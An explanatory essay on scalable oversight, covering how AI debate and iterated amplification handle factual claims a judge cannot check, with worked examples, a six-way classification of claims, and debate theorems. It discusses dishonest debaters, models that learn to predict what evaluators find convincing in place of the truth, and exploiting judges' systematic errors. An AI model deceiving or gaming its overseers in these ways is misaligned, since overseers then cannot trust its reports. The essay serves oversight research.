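# How AI Debate and Amplification Handle Facts the Judge Cannot Check

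## How debate and amplification end in claims of fact

AI debate and iterated amplification are two proposed methods for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. They belong to scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback when the systems know more, or can do more, than their overseers. Developers train these systems by rewarding good answers so that the model produces more of them. A program can score a game of Go or run the tests on a piece of code, but a person has to judge whether a research paper is good, and may reward one that only looks right. In *Writeup*, an account of experiments they ran at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and basing the pay on how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers.

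Debate and amplification both break a hard question into smaller ones until each is small enough for a person to handle. Some of the smallest questions are about a step of reasoning, which the person can check by thinking carefully, but others are about a fact, such as the result of an experiment, which the person cannot check by thought alone.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge, either a person or a weaker model the developers trust, reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win over many debates. To save human time, another model can learn to imitate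 the human judges and decide most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

The proposal depends on the assumption that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. If that holds, honest answers win more often and training favours them. But Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, pointed out in an interview with Filan (2021) that a win in a single debate is evidence for an answer only if the losing side played well and raised the relevant criticisms.

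Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a person who asks where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that could change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

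The passport debate leaves out nearly everything that bears on the choice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) shows part of the larger tree of possible arguments, with branches for jet lag, the cost of the flight and a business call at an awkward hour. The debate follows only one branch. If both debaters are strong, each picks the objection most likely to win, so the outcome on that branch is evidence about the branches they didn't explore. For the same reason, a debater may not change course. If Alice dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

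The leaf claim is the claim at which the debaters stop dividing the dispute and which the judge must decide directly. Suppose that in the vacation debate the flight leaves in three weeks and Alice does not resign. She might accept that the passport service takes two weeks but deny that the passport will then arrive before the flight. The judge can settle that by counting days, so the leaf is an inference. Alice might instead deny that the service takes two weeks. This is a factual leaf claim, one whose truth depends on the state of the world (here, what happens at the passport office) and not on whether a step of reasoning is valid.

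Some very large questions do come down to inferences. Barnes and colleagues give a small example in which a dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. Pressed for detail, the debater claims that five of them are no greater than 10, and then that two of those five are greater than 5. The judge now has only five numbers to test, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules against the claim. Irving and colleagues show that the same halving works for ranges far too long for anyone to count. They also imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to a single deduction about "functors" and "adjoints". A judge who does not know these terms could still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. Irving and colleagues concede that it is an open question whether people can do this reliably, but the judge does have all the information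 needed to check the deduction.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debate in much the same form, with human judges ruling only on the final sub-problem. Its argument that debate training could make a system safe assumes, among other things, good human input, meaning that the judges' rulings reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that reach them. A judge with no way to find out how long a passport takes cannot provide such input, however carefully they reason.

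### Iterated amplification

Amplification also ends in claims of fact, but it works by cooperation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person receives a hard question and asks a copy of the current model a series of subquestions that would help answer it. The person then combines the model's answers into an answer to the original question. The developers train the model to give that combined answer on its own, then repeat the process with the improved model as the assistant.

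At first the model answers at random and the person does all the work. The model learns to copy the person's simplest answers. It can then help a little, so the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. To save labour, another model learns to imitate the person's part. If everything goes well, the final model approximates a very large team of copies of the person.

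The idealised limit of this process is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It is a tree of people in which each person answers one question and may ask others subquestions, and they may do the same. Barnes explained it to Filan with the vacation question again. One copy of the person looks up the price of flights, another the climate of various places, and a third travel restrictions. These copies do very little reasoning and mainly look up facts, so the quality of the answer at the top of the tree depends on whether those facts are correct.

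The experiments by Christiano and colleagues avoided this difficulty by design. In one of the five tasks the model had to learn what happens when a fixed shuffle σ of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. The shuffle sends item x to position σ(x), and the question is where x ends up after k shuffles, written σᵏ(x). A program standing in for the person halved the problem at each step:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

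To find where x lands after twelve shuffles, for example, the program asks where it lands after six and then where that item lands after six more. The halving ends at the question "What is σ(x)?", which the researchers call a primitive question. Whenever the program asked a primitive question, it immediately received the correct answer, which did not come from the model. Under these conditions, amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

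That is good evidence that a model can learn from combined subanswers when the facts at the bottom are right, but the experimenters provided those facts, so it doesn't show where correct facts come from. Christiano and colleagues also sketch how a person might compare two designs for a city's transit system. The lowest-level questions are how many people use the present system, what comparable projects cost and how often the trains would run late, and someone has to have measured these things. By their account, the long-term results of building a transit system take ten years to appear.

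### The hidden coin

Irving and colleagues recognized that a debate has to rest on evidence the judge can trust. They discuss questions that come with more material than a judge could take in, such as whether an enormous photograph of the sky supports a theory about the early universe. The debaters can reveal small pieces of the photograph as they argue, but Irving and colleagues add a condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". Their example is a debate about whether a coin landed heads, which is useless if nobody shows the judge the coin.

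Suppose that both debaters have seen the coin and the judge has not. Alice argues for heads and Bob for tails. The judge can rely only on what they say, so a speech for heads that persuades the judge when the coin shows heads will persuade the judge just as well when it shows tails. Training therefore rewards the same speech in both cases, and the debater with the true answer has no advantage. If the coin is fair and both debaters argue as well as they can, the judge will be right half the time under any rule for choosing the winner, no matter how long the debate is or how skilled the debaters are.

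If a debater can uncover the coin, the judge may be able to settle the question even when it stays covered. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog to a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel during the debate. Alice can say that a certain pixel is green without revealing it. If that is false, Bob can reveal the pixel and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can accept the colour as settled. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie. They also ran a small automated test with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater, each committed in advance to one digit, took turns choosing the pixels,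 it sided with the honest one on 88.9 percent of the images. The rules let the liar pick misleading pixels but not alter them. A debate about the outside world needs some other way to ensure that debaters cannot alter the evidence.

A factual leaf therefore needs different treatment from a reasoning step. When a judge cannot follow an inference, the debaters can keep splitting it into smaller inferences until one is obvious, without any new information from outside. They can also split a factual claim, but the pieces include further facts. Bob may support the two-week passport claim by saying that the passport office advertises two weeks and keeps to what it advertises. The judge can look up the advertisement, which helps, but still has to find out whether the office keeps to it. Argument can move a dispute to a fact that is easier to observe, and it can expose a story that conflicts with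 things the judge has already seen, but it cannot produce an observation that nobody has made. In the cat debate, Alice answers the suggestion that a green spot is a blade of grass by noting that there would then also be green above or below it. Her inference has force only because someone can look at the neighbouring pixels.

Researchers who ran debates met this problem early and mostly avoided it. Barnes and colleagues dropped a physics question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a coiled spring toy, because their debaters could point to videos of the behaviour but could not explain it. They did not expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that the evidence happens to show something. Their choice made sense for studying reasoning, but many important questions in medicine and policy are more like the slinky question than like counting primes. Barnes told Filan about a related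 weakness. A model may rely on a rule of thumb that held throughout its training data, and a judge cannot confirm that it held without going back through the data.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) later outlined debates in which debaters should support any empirical claim with evidence the judge can examine, such as a link to a scientific paper or code the judge can run. A judge who has not received fully satisfactory evidence may leave the question at 50-50. That is the right verdict for the hidden coin. It stops a false claim from winning but leaves the question unanswered.

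### Caffeine and learning

Suppose someone asks such a system whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice answers yes and cites an experiment. In *Caffeine Enhances Memory Performance in Young Adults*, Sherman, Buckley and colleagues (2016) gave undergraduates a cup of coffee early in the morning, either decaffeinated or with about 180 milligrams of caffeine, and showed them a list of words half an hour later. In a memory test a few minutes after that, the caffeine group recalled 44 percent of the words and the decaffeinated group 34 percent. Bob replies that the same researchers found no benefit in the afternoon. If Alice disputes this, the leaf is a claim about what the paper reports, and the judge can settle it by opening the paper. The afternoon figures are 27 percent with caffeine and 30 percent without, a difference the researchers did not find significant.

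Bob could instead question whether the data are sound. Sherman and colleagues enrolled only students who regularly took caffeine, and told the morning group to eat and drink nothing beforehand. Perhaps the decaffeinated group did badly because they missed their usual coffee. That group did report a higher usual intake, about 107 milligrams a day against 69, although the difference was not statistically significant. Alice can reasonably answer that the afternoon students had also gone without caffeine that day, and caffeine did not improve their performance. Bob can reply that 20 students in each afternoon group were too few to reveal an effect. He can also object that the researchers dropped several students for very low scores and removed one more at random to make the morning groups equal. The paper reports all of this, and nothing in it suggests misconduct. But a judge would need the individual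 scores to tell whether the result would survive different exclusions, and a judge who doubted those scores would also need some check on how the laboratory recorded them.

Citing more papers raises more of these questions. *The Effect of Caffeine on Various Forms of Synaptic Plasticity* lists several human experiments in which caffeine helped memory, including one in which people who took it after studying pictures were better at telling them from similar ones a day later. *A Systematic Review of the Effect of Dietary Supplements on Cognitive Performance* credits caffeine with better alertness and reaction time but not with better memory, and *No Enhancement of 24-Hour Visuomotor Skill Retention by Post-Practice Caffeine Administration* reports no gain in a motor skill the next day. A debater might propose to go by the majority. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use an example of this form in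 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, where a claim holds if most of the correct published papers support it, and each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the claim. Their mathematics treats the judge's ruling on a subclaim as the answer of an oracle, a black box that answers queries. A human judge would have to decide two things about each paper. Reading it is usually enough to see whether it supports the claim, but whether it is correct depends on what happened in the laboratory.

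The debaters may also disagree about what a new trial would show. Bob might accept every number in Sherman and colleagues' paper but argue that recalling a list of words after a few minutes is not what people mean by learning in college, and that students who drank coffee before their lectures for a whole term would do no better in the examination. If nobody has run that trial, the judge has no paper or data to check. The debaters can argue from earlier experiments about which result is more likely, and the judge may find one debater more persuasive, but the judge can't see who was right until someone recruits the students and they take the examination.

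## Sorting a disputed fact by what would settle it

In the caffeine dispute, the judge could settle the claim about the afternoon figures by opening a paper, but settling the claim about a whole term of coffee required a trial that nobody had run. Before choosing how a debate should handle a factual leaf claim, a designer therefore needs to ask what observation would settle the claim, who could make it, what it would cost and when the result would arrive.

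*The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) sorts knowledge by what a language model must do to obtain it. The model can recall some things and work out others by reasoning. For others it has to search documents, ask a person who knows something nobody has written down, or run an experiment. Anything it can't get in these ways is inaccessible to it. The researchers tried this out in a simulated clinic, where one language model played a doctor who began with no information, and another, which knew the diagnosis, supplied the patient's answers and the test results. A step of reasoning or a Wikipedia search used 1 point, a question to the patient 2 and a laboratory test 3, values the researchers describe as largely arbitrary. When the patient had lupus, a doctor that could only reason never found the right diagnosis in fifty attempts, and neither did one that could only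 search Wikipedia.

Debaters may already know the answer but struggle to show it to a judge who has no reason to trust them. It is then more useful to sort claims by the observation that would settle them. Most claims fall into one of six classes.

### Six classes of factual claim

**Already recorded in a document.** One example is the share of words that Sherman and colleagues' paper reports its afternoon students recalled. Anyone with the paper can check that figure in a few minutes. Whether the students really recalled that share is a different claim. Nobody can observe their recall again, so the judge has to decide how far to trust the record.

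Some disputed facts are **observable now**. If the debaters disagree about how much caffeine is in a cup from the campus café, a laboratory could measure it this afternoon. The judge probably can't, so it matters who collects the cup and who reads the instrument.

**Settled by an experiment.** The term-long coffee trial belongs here because someone has to create the conditions and decide at random who drinks coffee. That takes months and costs much more than measuring a cup.

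**Settled by a later event.** Whether a passport will arrive before a flight is easy to check on the day of the flight, and developers can hold back the reward until then. If they want a verdict sooner, the debaters have to argue about the forecast. Irving and colleagues point out that when debaters do this step by step and each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that are plausible one at a time but very unlikely together. For example, a one-in-five chance of delay at one stage of a passport application sounds reasonable, but ten such independent delays in a row would happen about once in ten million applications. Irving and colleagues left open how a debate should deal with this.

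**Spread over more data than anyone can read.** The average amount of caffeine that a million students buy in a year may be available in shop records, but no judge can read them all. Debaters can narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving the data, as they did with prime numbers. Alice states the average m for the whole set and the averages m₁ and m₂ for two equal halves. The judge checks that m = (m₁ + m₂)/2, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. After about twenty rounds they reach a single student's record, which the judge can read. The debaters must be able to calculate the average of any subset and describe each subset in a way the judge understands, as Irving and colleagues note. They are also unsure whether the approach works without a simple rule, such as addition, for combining the parts. A debate about which article on cats is the best on the internet would have this problem.

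Some disputed facts are **never directly observed**. A student can report that coffee made a lecture more interesting, and others can see that the student stayed awake, but they can't observe the interest itself.

A claim can move from one class to another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a fact latent for anyone who cannot observe it directly, and gives Neptune as an example. Astronomers first inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. So before treating a claim as beyond checking, it is worth asking whether a better instrument or wider access would make it observable.

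### Facts that nobody can observe

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on debate and amplification, wrote about the hardest class in 2020, calling it "inaccessible information". Suppose developers train a model to predict what a person will say next. They can compare each prediction with what she says and correct the model when it is wrong. To predict well, the model may form a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But if the developers ask it to describe her thoughts, they have nothing to compare the answer with.

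Christiano defines a fact as accessible if the developers can check it, even once during training, or if the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly would also be correct about that fact. For example, a model that forecasts the next hour might also forecast the next month, though he was unsure how far to rely on this kind of generalization. He thought it unlikely in Alice's case, because a model can use a representation of her thoughts to make predictions without being able to put that representation into words.

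Developers could also train the model to describe the thoughts, but they might get one that predicts which description they will find most convincing. This model would behave exactly like an honest model on questions the developers can check, and would receive at least as much reward as the honest model on other questions, with more whenever the truth sounded slightly implausible.

Alex Flint gives a parallel from astronomy in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. People who have machine learning but not Newton's laws train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions until its predictions are accurate, then ask it why the planets move as they do. Because they don't know the law of gravity, they can reward an explanation only for being short and plausible, and a false explanation can be both. Flint presumes that the model has in some sense discovered Newton's laws,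 which is doubtful because ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets without them. If the model can do the same, the judge is in a worse position, because accurate predictions don't show that the model contains a true explanation.

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about a model trained on feedback from an evaluator who is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. For instance, an engineer might label ordinary code correctly but miss a subtle planted bug. Training on those labels could produce an honest model that reports its own beliefs about the code, or one that predicts what the engineer would say. Both get perfect scores, so selecting only for capable behaviour doesn't guarantee the honest model. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the model can learn, every fully capable model will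 predict the evaluator's verdict.

A judge in a debate is an evaluator of this kind. An opponent who points out errors should make the judge wrong less often, but the theorem still applies if the judge would be mistaken in any situation. The theorem does not show how likely the bad outcome is, and it covers only training that depends on the model's behaviour, not methods that examine its internal workings.

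Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough alone. He expected that models would eventually rely on knowledge that no tree of people asking one another questions would produce. He knew of no other approach that solved this problem, and he still considered amplification the best concrete plan available. A month later, he had sketched a method called learning the prior, which searches for background assumptions that people could use to make the predictions themselves. With that addition, he no longer saw a definite obstacle to either amplification or debate.

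### Convincing someone from 1800

The judge in a debate does not have to understand the whole case for an answer, so debate may be able to settle some claims that seem impossible to judge. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, doubted this. He imagined a time traveller trying to convince a judge from 1800 that the traveller had played Fortnite, an online video game, before the trip, while an equally knowledgeable opponent argued the other side. Hobbhahn thought the traveller would first have to persuade the judge that electricity, computers and the internet exist.

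Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the judge needs to see only a small part of the case. The full case might be a tree of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ claims that justifies the traveller's statement from things a person in 1800 knows or can easily test. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the debate might end at the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other slightly, which the judge can test. (Rubber balloons date from the 1820s, but people in 1800 could produce static electricity in other ways.) An opponent who loses on that point cannot then attack a different one. Hobbhahn accepted most of this reply.

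It works better for electricity than for Fortnite. Experiments with rubbed objects, and many others, might persuade someone in 1800 that a computer is possible, but they would not show that a company made a game called Fortnite or that this traveller had played it. Those are particular events two centuries in the judge's future, and nobody can deduce them from the laws of physics. A sensible opponent would grant everything about electricity and deny that the traveller had ever played. The judge would then have nothing to test, unless the traveller had brought a phone with the game on it. So the tree must contain observations that the judge can make and that bear on the particular event as well as on the general laws.

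The debaters also have to know the tree well. Someone who plays Fortnite every day may have no idea how a transistor works, and could lose to an opponent who asked. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in the theory of debate. Earlier work shows that a debater with the right answer has a winning strategy, but a model may not be able to find it. The paper also argues that an AI system's advantage over people is likely to come less from computation than from facts it has learned and people have not. If so, many important disputes will depend on such facts.

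In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes how a model could know something without being able to justify it. The model might learn how the world works from a large number of videos, with training trying many possible explanations and keeping one that fits. This search would be far more complex than anything the model could do while answering a question, and would produce too many intermediate results for the model to remember. As a debater, the model would then know the conclusion but not the steps that led to it, and could offer the judge little except a record of good predictions. Christiano presents this as a plausible way for debate and amplification to fail, not as a finding about existing models.

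A very large tree also lets a dishonest debater make an argument with so many parts that the opponent can't find the error in it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* sets out a form of debate with guarantees against this, but only for problems that split into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way, roughly those in which small errors about the parts do not overturn the conclusion. A conclusion that depends on a long chain of facts, all of which must be true, may not qualify.

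### When to admit ignorance

Sometimes no observation would settle a claim, or the only one that would is too slow or exceeds the checking budget, which is the number of factual claims the judge can verify in one dispute. In these cases, a debater should admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater for doing so, but only if they successfully argue that it is justified.

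In the vacation debate, Alice might say that nobody can answer with confidence because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali. Alice must then name an advantage of Alaska that the judge cannot weigh against it, and if she can't, Bob wins. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about who would win a certain board game, where the debaters can play at most 100 moves of the game. Alice says that the game will last too long to resolve. They then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question, and if he doesn't, Alice's plea succeeds.

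The same procedure suits factual claims. If Alice says that nobody can tell which way up the hidden coin is, she is claiming that no observation within the judge's budget and deadline would settle the question. Bob can refute her by uncovering the coin. He can refute the same claim about the afternoon figures in the caffeine paper by opening the paper. But if the judge needs an answer tomorrow, Alice could reasonably say that nobody can tell what a term of drinking coffee would do.

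If judges accepted every plea of ignorance, training would favour debaters who always pleaded ignorance, because a debater who never commits to an answer is never wrong. The system would then be useless. Irving and colleagues think developers would notice if that happened. A single unjustified plea would be harder to notice if the opponent also failed to see how to settle the question.

Forcing the judge to guess also has drawbacks. Lechner and colleagues study a mathematical model in which debaters learn from a series of verdicts. They construct problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k of the verdicts may be wrong, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each attempt, k wrong answers need cause only slightly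 more than k mistakes when k is large. The problems are worst cases, and every verdict in the model is yes or no, so the result doesn't show what happens when judges abstain. Still, it suggests that rewarding a winner at random on a claim the judge can't check could do more harm than leaving the claim undecided.

An undecided claim should stay on record. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which each AI agent must declare the questions it cannot answer, and its opponent can cross-examine it about them. The agents must record any point the debate fails to settle as a new uncertainty, which they can resolve later with new evidence or accept as a limit on what they can claim. Cooper and colleagues used a simpler rule in their clinic. The doctor gave a diagnosis only when its confidence passed a set threshold, and abstained if the budget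 ran out first.

### Choosing a method

A designer can usually start with the easiest observation that would settle the exact claim in dispute. If a claim combines several classes of fact, the debaters should separate them first. When the appropriate method is too slow or expensive, the debaters can argue that admitting ignorance is justified.

| Class of claim | Who can settle it, and when | Method |
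|---|---|---|
| Already recorded in a document | Anyone with the document, within minutes | Show the judge a verified quote, a passage that software has confirmed appears word for word in the source |
| Observable now | Someone with access and the right instrument, often the same day | Obtain a reading through a trusted channel, one that neither debater can falsify |
| Settled by an experiment | Researchers, after weeks or years | Have the debaters state what result each expects, then run the experiment if the budget allows |
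| Settled by a later event | Anyone, once the event has happened | Record each debater's forecast and use delayed verification, scoring it when the outcome is known |
| Spread over too much data to read | Many readers or a program, in a time that depends on the amount of data | Narrow the dispute to one record, or divide the reading among many assistants and check samples of their work |
| Never directly observed | Nobody | Check predictions on which the debaters disagree, and leave undecided whatever those predictions do not settle |

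## How many checks against the world a debate needs

A designer also needs to know how many factual claims the judge has to check before relying on the answer to a large question. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, this number does not grow with the length of the argument. One check is enough if repeating a check always gives the same result, but the published proof uses millions if the results vary.

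### One check when the answers are fixed

In their model, answering a question means following instructions in T steps, each producing a yes or a no. Most steps depend only on earlier ones. Others need outside information, so they query an oracle, a black box that stands for human judgement as well as search results, camera or sensor readings, and output from other software.

Suppose the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. Alice, who claims the result is yes, writes out all T steps. If the result is no, at least one step must be wrong, either because it doesn't follow from earlier steps or because it misreports the oracle. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks it with at most one query. Alice wins if the step is correct.

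The original debate theory allowed both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have had to search through every possible solution to win. In "doubly efficient" debate, the honest debater does little more work than answering the question would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The debate is called doubly efficient because the judge's work is also small.

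### Why one prover is not enough

The theory of interactive proofs studies how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Its best-known theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the right answer to any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and has almost no chance of convincing it of a wrong one. The theorem doesn't cover facts about the world. If it did, a judge could question one AI system without an opponent.

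But the theorem is false for computations that consult an oracle. Its proof turns the computation into polynomials, and since two different polynomials agree at few points, the verifier can expose a lie by testing a random point. Writing down the polynomials requires knowing the rule behind every step, and an oracle gives answers without a rule.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that if a result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the judge has to check them all. For example, the question might be whether a thousand hidden coins include an odd number of heads. Alice, the prover, can reverse the answer by misreporting one coin, and a judge who uncovers ten coins at random has a one percent chance of finding it. If Bob has also seen the coins, he can name the one Alice misreported, and the judge needs to uncover only that one.

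### When the answers vary

People disagree, and instruments give slightly different readings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also study an oracle that answers each query at random, with a fixed probability of yes. A query might go to a randomly chosen person, for instance, when three-quarters of people would say yes. Alice now claims that the whole computation would end in yes at least two-thirds of the time, while Bob says that it would do so less than a third of the time. At each step they do the following:

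1. Alice states the probability p that this step gives a yes, given the steps before it.
2. The debaters draw the result together. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is no greater than p, the step is a yes.
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it.
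4. If he stops it, the judge queries the oracle r times about this step and calculates the share of yes answers. Bob wins if that share differs from p by at least a set tolerance. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

Neither debater can control the draw, because the sum is random if either number is, and the copies can't communicate. A dishonest Alice has to state a false probability somewhere, and Bob can stop her there. The judge investigates at most one of the T steps. The theorem guarantees the honest debater wins at least 60 percent of the time. Running about 130 debates and taking the majority verdict would raise that to roughly 99 percent.

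### Conclusions that small errors can overturn

Bob can't catch an error smaller than the tolerance, so Alice could shade every probability slightly in her favour. Over a long computation the small errors might add up to a wrong answer. To rule this out, the theorem requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. Let O be the true oracle and O′ any other oracle. Then

|P(yes using O) − P(yes using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one query).

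If K is 10 and each probability is off by at most 0.001, the probability of the final answer is off by less than 0.01.

The published version of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) compares the average answer in a yes-or-no survey with whether the number of yes answers is odd. If 1,000 people respond and each answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the expected share of yes answers changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the odd-or-even result is wrong about 43 percent of the time. K is about 1 for the average and about 1,000 for the odd-or-even result. The debate about a thousand coins therefore needs only one check when the coins lie still and the judge can see them clearly, but the guarantee requires far more checks once each look at a coin is slightly unreliable.

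If a conclusion depends on a single fact, K is about 1, because an error about the fact causes an error no larger in the conclusion. K is large when many facts could each overturn the conclusion. For example, K is about 100 if a hundred nearly certain facts must all be true. A small K limits the amount of checking needed, but it does not protect against an oracle that is badly wrong about the one fact that matters.

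### The caffeine question again

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The reviewer must search for studies, discard those with clear flaws in their methods, and keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. The next steps are to combine the results statistically and look for reasons why the studies differ. The experiment by Sherman and colleagues would not qualify because it tested memory for words within an hour of one cup of coffee.

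Alice carries out the instructions and shows her evidence at each step. Suppose she discards a trial and gives a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob thinks the trial is sound and stops the debate. The judge asks human raters whether the trial has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 3/4.

The published tolerance is 1/(4d), where d = 150K. Even if K is 1, the share has to be within 1/600 of three-quarters, or between about 74.83 and 75.17 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not estimate K for the review. K would be small if the result barely depended on which doubtful trials Alice included. If there were ten doubtful trials and the decision to include or exclude any one of them could reverse the result, K could be as high as about 10.

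The raters can only settle questions about what people think of the trial. Settling a dispute about whether someone copied the exam marks correctly therefore requires checking the university's records.

### Twenty million samples

To estimate the share of yes answers, the judge takes r = 192 d² log 100 samples, where the logarithm is the natural one. For K = 1, d is 150 and

r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

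For K = 10, r is about 2 billion. The numbers are large because the proof requires a very precise estimate. With K = 1, the estimate must be within 1/1,200 of the true probability at least 98 percent of the time. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so making an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many samples.

These constants are not optimised. Hoeffding's inequality would give the same precision with a sixth of the samples, or about 3.3 million for K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That version uses different constants, and they advise readers to trust those if in doubt. Better constants would not remove the growth with K², so the protocol would still save queries only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

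Needing many queries matters less if each one takes little effort and can be repeated. A program could run a noisy software test millions of times. Asking millions of people about one caffeine trial is impractical, although a model trained to imitate raters could answer some of the queries.

Suppose Alice says there is a 75 percent chance that the coffee group will do better in the exam. A single trial can't show the judge whether 75 percent was right, because either result is compatible with her forecast. Checking it would take many trials, and nobody could repeat a term-long coffee trial that often. But if researchers enrolled enough students to make chance unimportant, the result would be close to a fixed answer, and one trial could settle a dispute between debaters who had each predicted a definite result.

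Repetition also helps only if the errors are independent. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the average of twenty million readings will still be about two degrees too high.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem gives the debaters access to the same oracle as the judge. During training, they would predict its answers from what they had learned instead of querying it. They may lie about those predictions, but an honest debater must be able to make them accurately. To estimate each probability, the honest debater in the proof draws 192 d² log(100T) samples, or about 50 million per step when K is 1 and T is 1,000. A language model might predict what raters would say without drawing any samples, because it has read so much of what people write. It has much less evidence for predicting how a new trial will turn out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model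 may overstate what AI systems can do here, and ask whether debaters with only approximate knowledge of the oracle could still succeed.

The theorem also assumes that the oracle is right. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe that theories of this kind treat human judgements as defining what is correct. That may be acceptable for questions of taste, but most people can be wrong about what happened in a laboratory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what a debate can achieve when the oracle errs on some queries. In slides about the paper, they add that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which builds on this line of theory, has to assume good human input.

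Finally, Alice must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. This excludes the kind of model Christiano described, which can produce a conclusion but not the steps that led to it.

### Letting the opponent give probabilities

Writing out a full argument can take a lot of work. For example, a debater who defends a large program would have to document every part of it in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. The judge consults the oracle only about the last subclaim reached.

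This helps when Alice makes an argument so complicated that neither debater can find the flaw. In earlier branching debates, Bob lost if he picked a sound part of the argument. Now he can give every doubtful part a somewhat lower probability, and Alice gains only if she can tell where he is wrong.

To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug show it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, would remove the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. By the same calculation, ρ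 is 11 if 55 percent of the studies are favourable and 51 if 51 percent are.

Alice can lose with a true but unstable argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as an error on the side of safety. Even if her argument is stable, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of only 1/ρᴸ⁺¹, where L is the number of levels in the argument. That is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five levels, so developers might need many debates to see that honesty is rewarded. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

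### Random checks without a second debater

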